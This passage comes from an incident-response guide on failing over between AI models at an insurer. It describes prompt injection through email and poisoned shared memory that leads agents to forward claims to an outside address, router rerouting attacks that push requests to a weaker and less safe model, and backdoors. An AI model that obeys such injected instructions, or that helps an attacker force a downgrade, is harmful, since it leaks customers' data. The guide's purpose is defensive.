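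| Poisoned memory or documents | Does nothing if the backup gets the same material, and makes matters worse if this contaminates a clean system | Restore a copy from before the poisoning |
| Stolen keys or a compromised gateway | Does nothing if the thief can reach both models, and makes matters worse if staff put the backup's key on the compromised machine | Replace the keys and go around the gateway |
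| Suspected backdoor | Helps if the backup is unrelated, but may do nothing if it has the same ancestry or training data | Keep the suspect files for study and take the model off the task |

Faults in the service around the model cause most outages. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 severe incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. A backup run by a different service can avoid all four. An older or smaller model from the same supplier is less certain to help. During an Opus 4.6 outage on 27 March 2026, a second Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, also began showing elevated errors, according to Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026). By then Anthropic had been investigating the Opus errors for more than four hours, so a customer who had switched to Sonnet that morning would have had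 to switch again.

Gateways can also fail. OpenRouter (2026), which connects customers to models from many suppliers, reported two outages in February 2026, lasting 38 and 35 minutes. Some users got errors on all of its APIs. Switching to another model through OpenRouter would not have helped them, but connecting directly to a supplier would have avoided the problem.

The repair also depends on where the fault is. If the data is poisoned, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends removing the bad documents and rebuilding the embeddings, the numerical index that software uses to find relevant text. The Coalition recommends returning to a secure version if the model is compromised, and changing the instructions and strengthening the controls if the fault is in the deployment. Switching models addresses only a compromised model, so staff should finish the diagnosis before they switch.

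### Automatic failover and human decisions

Cognigy, which sells software for customer-service agents, offers a typical form of automatic failover. The software first retries a failed request. If the retries also fail, it switches to the backup model after a set number of failed requests, from one to five. It uses the backup for up to 30 minutes, then automatically returns to the primary model.

Switching automatically when requests fail works well for outages, because the errors are easy to count, a needless switch does little harm, and waiting for a person would only prolong the interruption. It is poorly suited to a compromise, because a hijacked model that keeps answering produces no failed requests to trigger the switch.

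The rule can also take effect at the wrong time. Cognigy lists outdated or wrongly changed credentials as a possible cause of failover. Suppose a thief steals the primary's key and the insurer's staff cancel it. Requests to the primary then fail, and the software moves the work to the backup before anyone has checked whether the thief also has the backup's key. Half an hour later, the software tries the primary again, whether or not the investigation has finished. Staff should therefore pause automatic failover when they remove permissions.

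After a suspected compromise, software can stop the agents, but a person should decide when and how to restart them. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample division of duties, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does the work, and the legal team advises. *AI incident response plans*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists who can order a stop among the questions staff should be able to answer beforehand. The insurer also needs a deputy who can make these decisions at night and on holidays.

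A person may take half an hour to answer the phone and understand the problem. Most of the insurer's tasks can wait that long, but log analysis during a break-in is urgent, so the insurer could approve a restricted start in advance. The on-call engineer could then start the self-run model with an empty memory and no tools except read access to copied logs.

### Forced switches to a weaker model

An attacker may want the organisation to switch models. In the insurer's tests, 135 hostile inputs succeeded against candidate C but not against the primary, so they work only when C is processing the mail. An attacker who has one of these inputs may try to force a switch to C by flooding the primary with requests until it goes down.

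The best measurements of forced changes of model come from model routers, programs that send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. A router estimates how likely the stronger model is to give the better answer, and chooses that model if the estimate passes a threshold. An attacker can change the estimate by adding text to a request. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a news report that attackers used this method to steer GPT-5's router towards a less secure model and get harmful answers.

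Zhang's team tested four routers that chose between GPT-4o and the weaker Mixtral-8x7B, with the threshold set so that about half of normal requests went to each. They used 250 harmful prompts, some direct and some written to get past a model's safeguards. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4 percent of the prompts and Mixtral to 76 percent. If a share w of prompts goes to Mixtral, the expected percentage of harmful answers is

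76w + 10.4(1 − w)

On the most vulnerable router, an attacker who could see the router's scores raised w from 50 to 96.2 percent. The formula predicts that this would raise the rate of harmful answers from 43.2 to 73.5 percent, and the team measured a rise from 42.8 to 73.4 percent. The change of model therefore accounts for almost all of the extra harmful answers.

The same method worked less well on the other routers. On the most vulnerable router, it redirected 92 percent of the prompts that would otherwise have gone to GPT-4o, but on the least vulnerable it redirected only 9 percent. Some attempts sent more prompts to the stronger model, probably because the strange text made the requests look harder. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) reports an average downgrade rate of only 1.2 percent, but its attack was meant to push requests towards the stronger model, so the figure is weak evidence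 of how often deliberate downgrades would succeed.

Zhang and colleagues also built a filter that detected over 99 percent of the rerouting attacks they tried and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5 percent of normal requests. These experiments show how much a system's safety can fall when an attacker can choose the weaker of its models, but they do not measure how easily an attacker could trigger failover. The models tested are old, and a failover rule that counts errors differs from a router that classifies text.

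The insurer can make forcing a switch less useful to an attacker by giving the backup fewer permissions than the primary. If the primary fails under a sudden flood of requests, staff should treat the outage as a possible attack.

### Hostile text in the primary's records

The primary model leaves behind half-finished conversations and summaries of earlier letters, as well as its memory. All of these can contain an attacker's instruction, and sometimes the primary has reworded it, so a search for the original text misses it.

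For a model with memory, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends resetting the memory, separating sessions and deleting the conversation history. For a system that retrieves documents, it recommends quarantining the data source. The insurer should also restart unfinished claims from the customer's original letter, so that the backup reads nothing the primary wrote under the attacker's influence, although this repeats some work.

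To restore the memory, staff have to know when it was poisoned. A post by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions advises finding that time, returning to a checked copy from before it, and reviewing every decision made since. The first visible misbehaviour may come days after the poisoning, so staff should search the logs for when the instruction first entered the memory. If they cannot find it, starting with an empty memory is safer than guessing which copy is clean.

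Attackers can also target AI tools that analyse evidence, so the Coalition recommends considering isolated environments for these tools. The insurer should not use its only clean backup to read the attacker's messages and then connect the same running copy to customers' mail.

### When many customers move at once

There is some evidence that a backup supplier may slow down just when a failed rival's customers arrive. During a ChatGPT outage in June 2024, the search service Perplexity displayed an over-capacity message. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* attributes this to a surge in requests. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's failure to a database overloaded by its internal software, so Perplexity's surge could plausibly have come from users looking for a substitute. In another ChatGPT outage, DeepSeek's traffic rose 109 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather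 Steam*. This shows that people moved, but not that DeepSeek failed as a result.

The overlapping outages of 3 September 2026 are weaker evidence. ChannelNews' *AI Outage* also reports that Grok failed before ChatGPT, so users leaving ChatGPT cannot have started Grok's outage. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* reports that Cursor was disrupted that day despite its choice of suppliers, and that it blamed the problems at Claude and Grok.

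Most of this evidence concerns people using chat websites, and businesses with reserved capacity may fare better. The insurer should check how many requests a minute its backup contract allows and move its most urgent tasks to the backup first.

### A worked incident

Suppose the insurer has 40 agents that share an inbox and a memory. Together they open 10 claims a minute, and each agent loads the memory whenever it opens a claim. An alarm sounds if they send more than 40 emails to unfamiliar addresses within five minutes. All the numbers are invented.

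| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | A message arrives with an instruction to forward every claim to an outside "auditor". The first agent to read it saves the instruction in the shared memory |
| 09:04 | All 40 agents have loaded the instruction |
| 09:05 | The alarm sounds |
| 09:06 | Software removes the agents' permission to send email and write to memory. They have forwarded 60 claims |
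| 09:10 | Staff finish copying the logs, the inbox and the memory |
| 09:20 | A search of the logs leads staff to the message |
| 09:25 | Staff begin replaying the message and an ordinary claim on both models |
| 09:45 | The results are ready. Staff delete the message and restore the memory copy made at 02:00 |
| 09:50 | The backup starts, and a person approves each outgoing email |

The replay gives these results:

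| Input | Times the primary forwarded data (20 runs) | Times the backup forwarded data (20 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| The message, with clean memory | 14 | 0 |
| An ordinary claim, with the saved instruction in memory | 20 | 6 |
| An ordinary claim, with clean memory | 0 | 0 |

The backup ignored the instruction when it came in an email, but sometimes followed it when it appeared in memory, where it looked like the system's own note. The insurer therefore needs to clean the memory whichever model it uses. Switching to the backup is still useful because the attacker may send the email again.

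Suppose instead that staff switch at once. The backup starts at 09:08 with the old memory and full permission to send email, and forwards 3 claims in every 10. It sends 3 emails a minute, or 15 in five minutes, which is too few to trigger the alarm. The leak continues until staff see the replay results and stop the backup at 09:50.

| | Switch at 09:08 with the old memory | Switch at 09:50 with restored memory |
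|---|---|---|
| Claims forwarded before the switch | 60 | 60 |
| Claims forwarded after the switch | 126 | 0 |
| Claims that had to wait | 20 | 440 |
| Claims to recheck by 09:50 | 480 | 60 |
| Staff time at 5 minutes a claim | 40 hours | 5 hours |

The faster switch leaks twice as many claims as the original attack did. The slower one creates a queue of 440 claims. If 10 new claims arrive each minute and the backup can handle 15, it clears the queue in 88 minutes, by 11:18.

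Staff could not have known at 09:08 whether switching at once would be safe, and restoring service 42 minutes sooner matters little for claims that can wait a day. Candidate C withstands most attacks that beat the primary, so it might have ignored the saved instruction too, in which case nothing more would have leaked. For a more urgent task, the insurer could have started the backup at about 09:15 with an empty memory, no access to the shared inbox and a person approving every action. Blocking the outside address would also have helped, although the saved note might have contained other instructions.

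### Returning to the primary

After an outage, the main condition for moving back is that the service has stayed stable for a while. OpenAI fixed its routing error at about 15:17 UTC on 3 September, but Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) notes that OpenAI's status page later recorded another period of elevated errors. The insurer might wait for an hour of normal results from its own test letters before moving back.

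After an attack, the insurer should return only when all of these conditions hold:

- Staff know the cause and have removed it, including copies of the message and any stolen keys.
- The original attack fails in repeated replays on the repaired system.
- The primary passes its usual tests on ordinary claims and hostile inputs.
- Staff have checked the memory that the backup wrote during the incident, because it may contain hostile text as well.
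- The incident commander approves the return.

If the attack still works on the primary and other controls cannot contain it, the insurer should keep using the backup and prepare another backup.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring service in phases, with closer monitoring than usual. The insurer could start with 200 letters and have staff check each result. If the primary still mishandled 2 percent of letters, staff would have about a 98 percent chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of seeing at least one error. A rare attack could still escape notice, so the insurer should restore payments last. The backup has now read live mail, so the insurer has no unexposed backup until staff replace it. They should use a fresh copy and new keys, as they would after an exercise.

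The records should allow someone to reconstruct the incident without running it again. The Coalition explains that a model will generally not repeat its output exactly, so the insurer has to keep the original text. For each request, it should record:

- the time, the session and the identity of the user or agent
- the full instructions and input, and the complete answer
- the model's name and version
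- the documents and memory that the software added
- every tool call and its result

The six agencies advise running agents where they cannot write to the logs, so that a hijacked agent cannot erase its traces. The insurer should also record who ordered each switch, when, and on what evidence. The logs will contain customers' letters, so the insurer needs to limit access and decide in advance how long to keep them. If a regulator or customer later asks which claims the hijacked agents handled, staff can find all 60 by session and time.
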